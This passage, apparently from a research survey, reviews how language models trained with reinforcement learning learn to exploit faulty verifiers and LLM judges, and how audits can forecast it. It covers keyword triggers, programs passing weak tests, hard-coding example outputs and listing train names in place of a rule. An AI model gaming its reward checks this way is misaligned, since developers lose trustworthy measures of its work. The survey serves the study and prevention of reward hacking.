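| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and wrongly rejected answers mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every English answer, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. Consistently accepting a certain kind of wrong answer was far more harmful, even if the checker rarely did so at first. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both, the initial error rate fell but the results got worse, especially for OLMo.

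The two keyword faults, "Certainly" and "python", are the clearest problem for a verifier-only audit. If an auditor inserted each word into the same mixture of right and wrong answers, the two faults would have the same error rate, selection error and signed gap. But training stalled with one and collapsed with the other. Responses with "Certainly" usually went on to solve the problem, while those with "python" tended to contain code and an invented output.

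Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They sampled responses from the starting model and averaged the advantages that a perfect checker would give to those containing a given phrase. They then trained about 60 models, each with a checker that accepted any response containing a different three-word phrase. Training collapsed when the phrase was common and associated with wrong answers, and usually stalled when it was associated with right answers. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers tended to disappear. For example, "reason step by" and "let me verify" had similar conditional advantages, −0.13 and −0.14. But "reason step by" occurred in 12.8% of responses and led to a final accuracy of 2%, while "let me verify" occurred in 5.9% and led to 89%.

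The same fault in a checker can be harmless in one model and disastrous in another, and examining the checker alone cannot show which will happen. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned almost as well as with a perfect checker.

Arunkumar and colleagues present their forecast as a positive answer to this negative result, and selection error does contain information that an average error rate lacks. But their audit worked partly because they had thought to include padded explanations among the templates, and in their task padding lowered the true score. A keyword's effect on the quality of a response is less fixed, because it depends on what else the policy writes with it.

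### What fuzzing and test-suite audits measure

Most audits of real verifiers report how often a checker accepts wrong responses or rejects right ones. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, used fuzzing, which feeds a program many systematically altered inputs to find faults. Ray altered answers to mathematics, tool-use and coding tasks and ran them through deliberately faulty checkers and stricter versions. The faulty checkers accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong responses, respectively, and the stricter ones accepted none. These percentages depend on the mix of alterations as well as on the checkers.

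Ray also tested existing software. The library math-verify accepted 10 of the 60 responses that Ray counted as wrong. All ten contained the right value but did not properly mark it as the final answer. Another checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 responses in the full set, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls because it could not read any of them. A low false-positive rate therefore means little unless the auditor also reports how many responses the checker could read.

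An average error rate can also hide which answers a checker gets wrong. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four mathematics checkers on answers that were off by one. Three rejected them all, and the fourth accepted 16%. The fourth allows a relative error of 0.0001, so it accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller. The 16% is therefore the share of Xin's sample with correct answers of at least 10,000. A designer can ignore this fault only if the tasks have small whole-number answers. When Egashira and colleagues deliberately added the same tolerance to their checker for decimal sums, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct stalled during training.

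Audits of code are harder to do without a model, because someone has to write plausible wrong programs. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. An attack counted only if the program passed the tests and behaved differently from the reference fix. The success rate depended on the attacker as well as the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. The stronger model's rate fell to 32.0% when it could not see part of the reference fix, which a policy in training would not see either.

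Rajan also audited graders without a language model, by corrupting the reference outputs of scientific tasks in known ways and submitting them to the real graders. Five of 40 graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. None of the single-attempt attacks had succeeded on those five tasks, and a more persistent attacker failed on the four that it finished. The audit had found real faults that even a capable model trying to cheat did not exploit. Rajan makes no claim about training. Zhang (2026) found a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out tasks in a controlled comparison of weak and strong tests, reported in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*.

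A different fault occurs when the tests contradict the task description, so that no honest solution can pass. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) uses language models to translate the description and the tests separately into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and then checks whether the two conflict. With the best model for each measure, it detected 72.8% of planted conflicts and proved 51.1%. Finding these tasks before training seems worthwhile even without a forecast, because honest attempts earn nothing on them and only cheating can be rewarded. Similarly, models learned to pursue the hidden reward for "silver" sooner when the visible task was impossible.

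### What depends on the policy

A fixed set of test responses also becomes less representative of the policy's outputs as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates come from such sets. In one study they cite, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers got stronger. An audit before training may therefore underestimate later errors, although no one has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

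One model may learn from a perfectly accurate reward while another does not. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that learning can be extremely slow if a model's responses all earn similar rewards, and that the same reward can vary widely across one model's responses but hardly at all across another's. This is why Arunkumar and colleagues needed *u*, and why a pilot run is hard to avoid.

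An audit of the verifier alone can show which kinds of response the verifier rewards too highly and whether it ranks the tested responses correctly. It cannot show whether a policy will produce the over-rewarded responses, how soon they will spread, or how far true performance will fall. A designer can fix the verifier without knowing those things, which is probably the best reason to run the audit.

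## Audits that also sample the starting policy

Sampling a few thousand responses from the starting policy takes little compute compared with a training run, and it shows which of a verifier's faults the policy already triggers. Selection error, which Arunkumar and colleagues computed from template texts, cannot show this because the policy might never write such texts. Egashira and colleagues sampled 10,240 responses from the starting policy to measure how common each trigger phrase was, but they used the results to explain their training runs, not to forecast them. Four other studies, all on verifier errors rather than task shortcuts, made forecasts and compared them with what a model later did.

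### Weak tests for short programs

Zhang trained models on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Each exercise comes with about three tests, which accept many wrong programs. The MBPP+ extension adds about 105 tests per exercise. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and ran them against both sets of tests. An exercise's leakiness is the fraction of programs that fail the added tests among those that pass the original ones. If 10 programs pass the original tests and 4 of them fail the added tests, the leakiness is 40%.

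Zhang then trained the model with GRPO on 250 tasks, for 400 steps with each of five random seeds. The experiment had two versions, which differed only in whether programs earned a reward for passing the original tests or the extra tests. Zhang preregistered the main analyses, which would count the weaker original tests as harmless on average if they lowered the model's score on held-out tasks by less than 1.5 points.

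The audit predicted well which tasks would give undeserved reward. Across 216 tasks, leakiness before training had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of programs rewarded during training that failed the extra tests. Controlling for task difficulty lowered this only to 0.79. On the 77 tasks the audit had flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

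But the policy did not learn to collect more of this reward. Programs that failed the extra tests made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise. The model trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more reward than the one trained on the extra tests, but scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 held-out tasks. The upper 95% confidence limit for that gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set.

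Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models:

| Model | Rank correlation with leakiness | Undeserved share, leaky minus other tasks | Undeserved share during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.80 | 43.8 points | flat |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.81 | 45.6 points | fell slightly |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.70 | 34.4 points | flat |

The word "undeserved" overstates the problem somewhat, because the extra tests have faults of their own. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs from the Qwen model that failed the extra tests and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Many of the others had failed because of a faulty test, an input that the task ruled out or a time limit. Zhang's first rules for this check gave a figure of 68.8%, and each revision lowered it.

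The small average difference could also hide some damage. On the 47 leaky held-out tasks, the Qwen model trained on weak tests scored 1.60 points lower. But Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, and DeepSeek-Coder showed a gap of similar size in the opposite direction.

### Locating a leak and predicting that it will grow

A policy that learned nothing would have produced much the same correlation, so the figure of 0.80 doesn't show that the audit forecast learned exploitation. The audit measures how often the starting model's wrong programs pass the weak tests on each task, and the first steps of training repeat that measurement with new samples. The correlation was 0.77 early in training and 0.76 late. Zhang's result therefore shows that 16 samples are enough to rank tasks by leakiness and that training hardly changed the ranking. To predict that a policy will learn to use a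 leak, an audit has to forecast that wrong programs will earn a growing share of the reward.

Several of Zhang's observations help explain why they did not. If a group contains a correct program and a wrong one that passes, both get the same advantage. In about 12% of the Qwen model's groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so only wrong programs got a positive advantage. Training therefore pushed towards wrong programs on some tasks, but it had no single trick to reinforce. On the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. The untrained models had also been making the same mistakes. On 9 of 11 persistent leaks, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' undeserved passes as among the trained models'.

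Li and colleagues describe mathematically how a trained policy would behave if it merely inherited its errors from the starting policy. If training maximises reward but penalises drift from the starting policy, the best achievable policy keeps the relative odds of any two responses that earn the same reward. Suppose 30% of the programs a model writes for some task are correct, 10% are wrong but pass, and the rest fail. Training can remove nearly all the failures, but correct programs still outnumber wrong ones that pass by three to one, so a quarter of the rewarded programs are wrong both before and after training.

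In this example, the fraction of the model's programs that are wrong but pass rises from 10% to 25%. The number of wrong programs that pass can therefore rise while the share of reward they earn stays flat. In longer runs of the Llama model, Zhang found a slight rise in that number by one of two estimates, mostly early on, when the model was also passing more tests with correct programs.

Zhang's runs had no penalty for drift, so they could depart from this ideal. Li and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer tends to spread only if the verifier accepts it on many prompts, which would explain why verifier errors stay flat in some studies and take over in others. This fits Zhang's results, since each task's weak tests accept different wrong programs, but Li and colleagues' evidence comes from a tiny multiplication network.

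Zhang's null result may be due to training for only 400 steps, so Zhang trained the DeepSeek and Llama models again for 800 steps, with three seeds each, and found no growth in either. The evidence is good for DeepSeek but weak for Llama, where the test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points. All three models are also small, and a larger one might find a more general way to pass weak tests.

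The audit is useful for choosing which tests to repair, even if it cannot predict growth. Half of the undeserved reward came from 18 of the 250 tasks. The models also tended to earn it on the same tasks (leakiness correlated at 0.69 to 0.75 between models), so a designer could probably audit the tests with one model before training another.

### Exposure to a judge's loopholes

A loophole in a judge model may be much easier to learn, because the same short text can fool the judge on almost any problem. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, the judge tended to accept a stock opening phrase as an answer, and the policy eventually gave that phrase in 94% of its outputs. A judge may have many such loopholes, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tests whether an audit can predict which one a policy will exploit first.

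The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and it trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A judge model compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. The researchers studied 14 patterns already known to fool some judges, such as meaningless symbols and unsupported claims to be correct. They measured two quantities for each pattern before training:

- the *false-positive rate*, the share of 471 problems on which the judge accepted a fixed example of the pattern;
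- the *propensity*, the share of 4,000 responses from the starting policy that consisted mainly of the pattern.

exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

Each update used 256 responses, so multiplying exposure by 256 gives the number of undeserved rewards to expect per update at the start of training. A pattern that makes up 2.13% of responses and fools the judge 61% of the time earns about 3.3 rewards per update.

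The untrained policy hardly ever produced any of these patterns, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these percentages across three versions of the starting policy so that every pattern had each percentage once. A judge's false-positive rate for a pattern was the same in all three versions, and only the policy's propensity to produce it changed. The experiment therefore tests whether propensity causes exploitation, not just whether the two are correlated.

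The researchers did 36 main runs of 300 updates each. Twenty-four covered every combination of four judges, the three starting policies, and easy or hard problems. Nine used three further judges on hard problems, and three used a policy with no planted patterns. The researchers tested each policy every ten updates. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong answers that used it and passed the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive tests. This happened in 12 of the 36 runs.

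| Score before training | Named the first exploited pattern | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one, and the figures are for the 24 runs with the first four judges. The false-positive rate scores well mostly because it rules out the many patterns that a judge never accepts, and only 9 of the 336 combinations of run and pattern ended in exploitation. Picking the winner among the plausible patterns is harder, and the highest false-positive rate identified it only half the time. In 5 of the 12 runs, the winner had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

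Judges' accuracy on ordinary answers wrongly predicted which of two judges the policy would exploit more. One judge was a fine-tuned version of the other and graded the policy's ordinary answers with 97.9% accuracy, against 93.3% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

The perfect record of 12 out of 12 is limited evidence because the 12 runs began from only three starting policies. The planted patterns also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would likely include by accident. The researchers therefore ran six more experiments, each with its own starting policy and only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% or 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that the policy produced one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often. The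 table shows one run for each pair, with exposure measured in expected rewards per update.

| Pair | More frequent pattern | More readily accepted pattern | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.13% × 61%, exposure 3.33 | 0.59% × 90%, exposure 1.35 | the more frequent |
| 2 | 2.46% × 69%, exposure 4.33 | 0.66% × 86%, exposure 1.46 | the more frequent |
| 3 | 1.87% × 30%, exposure 1.43 | 1.40% × 90%, exposure 3.23 | the more readily accepted |

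The researchers recorded their predictions before training, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six runs. This is probably the strongest evidence that an audit needs both quantities. Auditing only the judge would have led to the wrong prediction for the first two pairs, and sampling only the policy would have done so for the third.

For a task shortcut, the rule's accuracy would replace the false-positive rate. Propensity would be harder to measure than it was here, because a program can recognise a meaningless symbol but cannot easily tell whether a paragraph of reasoning followed the rule about unbroken stretches.

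### Hard problems and later takeovers

The policy exploited a judge only on hard problems, which it had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, patterns did not spread even at exposures of up to 9.4 rewards per update.

GRPO compares each response with others in its group, which explains most of this. The judges that the policy could exploit accepted about a fifth of all responses on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones. An exploit that works 61% of the time is therefore well above average on hard problems but slightly below average on easy ones, where training should discourage it. The researchers estimate that an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, but acceptance rates also differed within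 a single source.

Exposure leaves out this comparison with the average, but the researchers also tried a score that includes it. This score uses the formula for the initial push on a strategy, with the false-positive rate as the success rate. It also correctly identified the first exploited pattern in all 12 main runs and all six two-pattern runs, and its AUROC was 0.993. It requires one more measurement, the share of the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts, but it seems the better choice for an audit.

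Neither score predicts which pattern the policy will be using at the end of training. In six runs, the policy began to exploit another pattern after the first, and each time the judge accepted the later pattern more readily. In three of the four runs with the first two pairs in the table, the second pattern began to spread 10, 20 and 130 updates after the first and had replaced it by the end of training. As the first pattern spreads, it raises the average reward, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still gain. In the fourth run, the first pattern was not replaced because the policy had stopped producing the more readily accepted one. False-positive rates may therefore be a better guide than exposure to which pattern the policy will be using at the end of a long run, as long as it still samples the more readily accepted pattern.

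The researchers also simulated repairs by repeating four of the runs with a rule that blocked one pattern, again recording their predictions beforehand. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the run where exposure was wrong, the predicted pattern fooled the judge 30% of the time, but the judge was already accepting 26% of all responses, so the pattern had almost no advantage. In two of the four runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. The policy then exploited another pattern only 10 or 20 updates later than before, so blocking the most exposed pattern does little good if another is nearly as exposed.

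### Policies without planted patterns

All of this depends on the policy producing the patterns, which it almost never did without the special fine-tuning. Of 174,760 responses from the original model, 19 contained any of the 14 patterns, or about one in 9,200. Even if a judge accepted all 19, the policy would receive less than 0.03 rewards per update for them. No pattern in the main runs took off with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per update, about 70 times as much. The three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 updates. In another run without planted patterns, the policy produced five such responses out of 76,800.

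This seems to conflict with Prime Intellect's planted keywords. "Tuesday" reached nearly half of all stories in 100 updates, although it began with an exposure of only 0.2 rewards per update, well below 1.92. But there were three important differences:

- Stories without the keyword earned nothing, so the rare story that contained it had a very large advantage. The judges were already accepting about a fifth of ordinary responses to hard problems. By the push formula, the initial push towards "Tuesday" was about 200 times the push towards all 14 patterns together, even if a judge accepted them 90% of the time.
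- Prime Intellect's learning rate was 100 times as high.
- A model can add a keyword to an otherwise normal story, but a response that fools the judge has to replace the solution.

The push formula also explains why rarity causes a longer delay in one experiment than in the other. When a rare pattern competes with many ordinary responses that earn rewards, the push is proportional to the pattern's propensity *p*, so its share grows at a rate proportional to *p*². The time until its share starts rising rapidly is therefore roughly proportional to 1/*p*, compared with 1/√*p* for the keywords. A tenfold drop in propensity multiplies the delay by about ten for such a pattern but only about three for a keyword.

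The judge experiments agree with the 1/*p* estimate. Across the 12 first exploits, the onset was close to 280 divided by the expected rewards per update. The researchers used this relationship to predict a range of onsets for each of the six two-pattern runs. All six onsets fell within their ranges but came early, at 62% to 73% of the central estimate. For a policy without planted patterns, the same relationship gives an onset after at least 10,000 updates. That is too far beyond the data to treat as a forecast, but it shows that 300 updates were too few to distinguish a harmless loophole from one the policy would exploit later.

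The more serious problem is that an audit would probably have found nothing to rank. At a rate of one in 9,200, a sample of 4,000 responses is more likely than not to contain no example of any pattern. The experiments show that exposure can rank loopholes that a policy already uses in roughly 1% of its responses, but not loopholes that it has yet to discover.

A policy could still reach such levels without anyone intending it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* cites a finding by Khalifa and colleagues that reinforcement learning can revive cheating when only about 1% of the earlier fine-tuning examples contain it. Sampling the policy after fine-tuning would be a sensible way to check for such cheating.

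### Forecasting the onset under new training settings

The relationship between exposure and onset holds only for one set of training settings. *SimHack* attempts a more general forecast using 325 training runs, which covered 33 combinations of settings and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. The runs trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B to solve programming problems. In most runs, the verifier had a fault that let a model earn full reward by supplying its own tests. Onset was the point at which half of all rollouts exploited the fault.

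Since the initial rate of exploitation does not determine the onset, SimHack simulates the training run:

1. For each prompt, estimate how often the starting policy solves the problem, exploits the fault or does neither. The researchers used 1,024 responses per prompt.
2. Take the prompts scheduled for the next update and draw imaginary rollouts at those rates.
3. Compute advantages as GRPO would, then adjust the rates for every prompt. The adjustment uses fitted weights for how strongly a correct solution or an exploit on one prompt affects behaviour on the others.
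4. Repeat until the end of training, and run the whole simulation 100 times to get a distribution of onsets.

The researchers fitted the weights to ten runs of the small model, then forecast the onset for the larger model under eight combinations of learning rate, prompt order and number of rollouts. They had trained the larger model ten times under each combination, and compared the forecast with five of those runs, chosen at random. SimHack's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% when the other five runs were used as the forecast. SimHack also ranked the eight combinations by onset more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67.

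A simulation can beat real runs here because onsets vary so much from run to run that the median of five is a poor estimate. The average errors are slightly too low, though. Both methods had an error of exactly zero for the combination with the lowest learning rate, probably because no run reached the onset and the researchers recorded the final update instead. Without that combination, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. SimHack was hardly better than the five runs at predicting an early onset, the point by which a fifth of the runs have passed the threshold.

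The forecasts were useful for choosing a prompt order. The researchers simulated many orders of the same prompts and chose four that seemed to delay exploitation. In real training, the average onset under these four was 96.6% later than under four ordinary orders. Starting with the easiest problems, a common practice, led to a relatively early onset. The researchers suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when correct solutions are rare and compete little with exploits. More rollouts per prompt also tended to make the onset earlier, presumably because the policy has more chances to find the exploit.

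Another set of runs resembles Zhang's experiment but had a different outcome. The prompt showed a few example tests, and a program could earn full reward by passing only those. At first, most of the programs that did so were genuine but wrong attempts to solve the problem. Programs that just returned the expected outputs for the examples were much rarer, but they came to dominate. A policy can use that trick on any problem with visible examples, whereas a wrong attempt usually passes on only one problem. Counting undeserved passes before training, as Zhang did, would not have distinguished the two kinds of program.

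SimHack is limited as an audit because it needs reference runs on the same collection of prompts. It can learn how an exploit spreads only if the exploit occurs in those runs and a detector recognises it, so it gives no warning of exploits that the runs never contained. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model, so the method is worthwhile for a developer who wants to compare many settings.

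### Estimating rates too low to measure

If sampling finds no exploits, a designer might still want to know whether the policy would produce one in ten thousand responses or one in ten billion. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate such rates with importance sampling. The idea is to start the model's reasoning with a few words that make an exploit more likely, let the model continue, and then correct for the head start:

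estimated rate = average of (1 if the response exploits, otherwise 0) × *P*/*Q*

Here *P* is the probability that the model would have written the opening words itself, and *Q* is the probability that their source would write them. If the source writes an opening once in 100 attempts and the model would write it once in a million, each exploit that follows that opening counts as 0.0001 of an exploit.

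The method works best with openings the model could plausibly write. EleutherAI got them from a copy of the model fine-tuned on exploits that included no reasoning. When this copy reasoned before answering, its reasoning still resembled the original model's but led to exploits more often.

EleutherAI tested the method by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20b on examples of exploits, rather than using reinforcement learning, and testing the model on other types of exploit at several points during training. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that EleutherAI chose this approach because it had found it harder than expected to get models to exploit faulty verifiers through reinforcement learning.

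| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The early estimates were too low by a factor of several hundred to about 100,000. They became roughly right only once exploits were common enough to count directly. A low estimate would therefore not be evidence that a training run is safe. (An estimate can exceed 100% because *P*/*Q* can be greater than 1.)

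The trend in the estimates was more informative. EleutherAI used it to predict, from the first few checkpoints, which types of exploit would eventually exceed a rate of 10%. The AUROC was 0.90 at first and 1.00 slightly later. But there were only 16 cases, 6 of which exceeded the threshold. Eight of the other ten came from models trained on unrelated data, so the task was mostly to distinguish a model trained on exploits from models that were not. EleutherAI considers the task too easy.

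Fine-tuning on exploits also shows the model what an exploit looks like, so it never has to find one, which is the main difficulty. Since the trend comes from several checkpoints, the method would at best give an early warning during training and could not predict exploits before training starts.

Why the estimates were low may matter more than the forecasts. EleutherAI searched the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the successful exploits followed reasoning with no such word, compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. Most early exploits seem to have been accidents, in which ordinary reasoning led to code that the faulty verifier accepted. Sampling with openings that announce a plan to cheat misses these cases, and an audit that looks only for deliberate cheating probably would too.

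## Guessing and enumeration in policies trained with RLVR

Most evidence about task shortcuts in RLVR comes from observing models during or after training. Researchers rarely ran simple baselines first, but we can still ask in each case whether one would have predicted what the policy did.

### Multiple-choice questions

With four options, a model that has no idea of the answer still earns a reward a quarter of the time, as a designer can work out without running anything. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, tested how much this matters for training. They write the chance that a model picks the right option after flawed reasoning as

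chance of a lucky answer = (1 − λ) × *s* + λ/*n*

Here *n* is the number of options, λ is the weight of blind guessing, and *s* is the model's tendency to choose the right option anyway, for instance because the others are obviously wrong. A baseline that guesses blindly measures only 1/*n*.

The researchers trained two models with GRPO on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options. They varied the number of options by deleting wrong ones at random. They also made two-option versions that kept either the wrong option the model chose most often or the one it chose least often. The table gives accuracy on ten-option questions after training.

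| Training questions | Blind guessing | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten options | 10% | 58.6% | 50.1% |
| Four options, random | 25% | 56.2% | 48.6% |
| Two options, random | 50% | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Two options, most tempting | 50% | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| Two options, least tempting | 50% | 49.4% | 39.9% |

Blind guessing scores 50% on all three two-option versions, but Qwen's accuracy after training differed by 7 points between them. Raising the guessing rate from 10% to 50% lowered its accuracy by only about half that amount, and some of that drop had another cause. Models did best when the test questions had as many options as the training questions. When Qwen added eight wrong options to each two-option question, training on the expanded questions gave 50.7% accuracy, slightly more than training on the original ten-option questions.

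With the least tempting wrong options, the policy soon answered many questions correctly in every attempt, and its responses became shorter. Guo and colleagues interpret this as the policy skipping the reasoning. Part of the explanation may simply be that GRPO provides no training signal on a question when every attempt succeeds.

The policy's own answers were a better guide than the number of options. The researchers sampled answers from a model and counted its mistakes to find the wrong options it chose most often. Sampling the model about to be trained worked best. Options selected using the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 gave slightly worse results than random ones, although these differences are small.

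They also estimated how often the two models reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, using DeepSeek-V3.1 as a judge and people to check its verdicts. The rate was 24.1% with two options and 9.5% with ten. Blind guessing is five times less likely to succeed with ten options than with two, but such answers were only about 2.5 times rarer, so the models probably reached many of them by eliminating options. This compares question formats, not stages of training, so it does not show that either model learned to guess more.

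More convincing wrong options helped more than removing the options. On medical questions, the researchers repeatedly replaced weak options with ones that fooled the model. Average accuracy after training was then 42.6% for Qwen and 51.9% for Llama, compared with 40.8% and 50.5% when they turned the questions into short-answer ones. However, a new "wrong" option may be right. This happened at some point for 222 of 5,000 questions, for example when the generator offered "vitamin B1" alongside "thiamine". A check for equivalent answers caught these cases, which would otherwise have caused the verifier to mark a correct answer wrong.

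### Collapse onto one label

A policy can also settle on a constant answer that earns almost no reward. In *RLiD*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to read a situation and a menu of actions, then pick a label such as A or B without writing any text. Pretrained models tend to favour early letters whatever the options are. *RLiD* reports that if the menu is always in the same order, reinforcement learning can amplify this preference until the policy nearly always picks the same label.

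They therefore shuffled the menus during training, but this was not always enough. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with four moves on each menu, a small Qwen model still collapsed onto one label unless the researchers added a penalty for using the labels unevenly. It solved 5.9% of the puzzles without the penalty and an average of 44.5% with it.

Always choosing A from a shuffled menu is the same as moving at random. A designer who tried this as a baseline would have dismissed it for its very low score, so ranking baselines by accuracy would not have predicted that the policy would end up doing it. Counting the labels the untrained model picks from shuffled menus would have given better warning.

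Shuffling can also lower performance when the labels could carry useful information. In Sokoban, the moves can be listed in a fixed order, so that each label always means the same direction. In one comparison, a policy trained this way solved 70.1% of puzzles, against 64.5% with shuffled labels.

### Filters for guessable questions

Many developers remove guessable questions before training. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, describes one such filter in its Kimi k1.5 report, available in Chinese as *Kimi k1.5技术报告中文版* (2025). Moonshot excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions. For each remaining question, it had a model guess the answer eight times without reasoning, and dropped the question if any guess was right.

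This is a strict test. If the guesses are independent, the chance of dropping a question on which each guess succeeds with probability *g* is 1 − (1 − *g*)⁸:

| Success rate of one guess | Chance of dropping the question |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 25% | 90% |

The filter also drops questions that the model can solve without writing out its reasoning or whose answers it has memorized. Moonshot reports that allowing eight guesses removes most of the easily exploited questions, but it did not compare training with and without the filter, so we don't know whether training on the discarded questions would have led the model to guess.

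*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a broader filter based on the form of the question and its answer. It removes questions whose wording suggests a short list of candidates, and questions with only a few possible answers, such as the rank of a matrix. It also removes questions whose answer is unusually common in the collection, such as 0, 1 or π. This last rule uses a constant-answer baseline as a filter. The stated reason is that guessable questions can teach a model to guess within its chain of thought.

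But rewarded guesses do not always lead to a policy that guesses better. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) compares hard problems that a model learned during training with hard problems that it failed to learn. Even among correct responses, the reasoning was much worse on the unlearned problems. It improved early in training on the learned problems but stayed poor on many of the unlearned ones. A lucky answer to one problem may be of little use on the next, as with the wrong programs that passed Zhang's weak tests.

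### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

A trick that works on every problem is more dangerous, and *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* documents one that a few lines of code could perform. Each task describes several trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that covers all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The verifier runs the rule on those same trains, so it also accepts an answer that lists the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a general rule. This is a verifier error because the instructions ask for the underlying pattern.

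Isomorphic perturbation testing detects such answers by running them on a second version of the task, in which every train and car has a new name but the colours and other properties are unchanged. The rule about red cars still works, while a list of old names fails. The researchers count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. The test needs no access to the model's reasoning, and it also catches disguised lists. In one task, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a rule, but it required the train to contain one of several cars identified by name.

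The researchers gave each model 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows the number of shortcuts at each level for selected models, and the share of hard tasks each model solved with a real rule.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
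| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

A program that copies the eastbound labels from the prompt would pass the original check on all 1,000 tasks. A designer who ran this program through the verifier would have found both the fault and the form of the exploit. The program scores 100% at every level, so its score would not have shown where the exploit would occur. Over 90% of the observed shortcuts came from the harder half of the tasks. The push formula suggests this is because listing always succeeds, so its margin over the policy's average is largest where the policy rarely finds a real rule.

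The baseline also would not have predicted which models would enumerate instead of finding a rule. GPT-5 nano produced about three quarters of all the shortcuts. On the hard tasks, the original verifier would have credited it with solving about 77%, but it found a real rule for only 3%. GPT-4o failed almost every hard task without enumerating, so failing was not enough to make a model enumerate. GPT-5 mini enumerated only when it had more time to reason, and the extra time also helped it find more real rules.

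None of the models that the researchers classed as not trained with RLVR used a shortcut. The researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, which weakens the comparison with RLVR-trained models. The Ministral models often wrote answers with invalid syntax, which gave them fewer chances to pass either check.

The two large Olmo models are a better comparison. According to the researchers, Olmo 3.1 had the same training setup as Olmo 3 but more RLVR. Olmo 3.1 used 13 shortcuts and Olmo 3 used none, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the extra training seems to have changed other things too, since Olmo 3.1 solved only 81% of the basic tasks, compared with 99% for Olmo 3.

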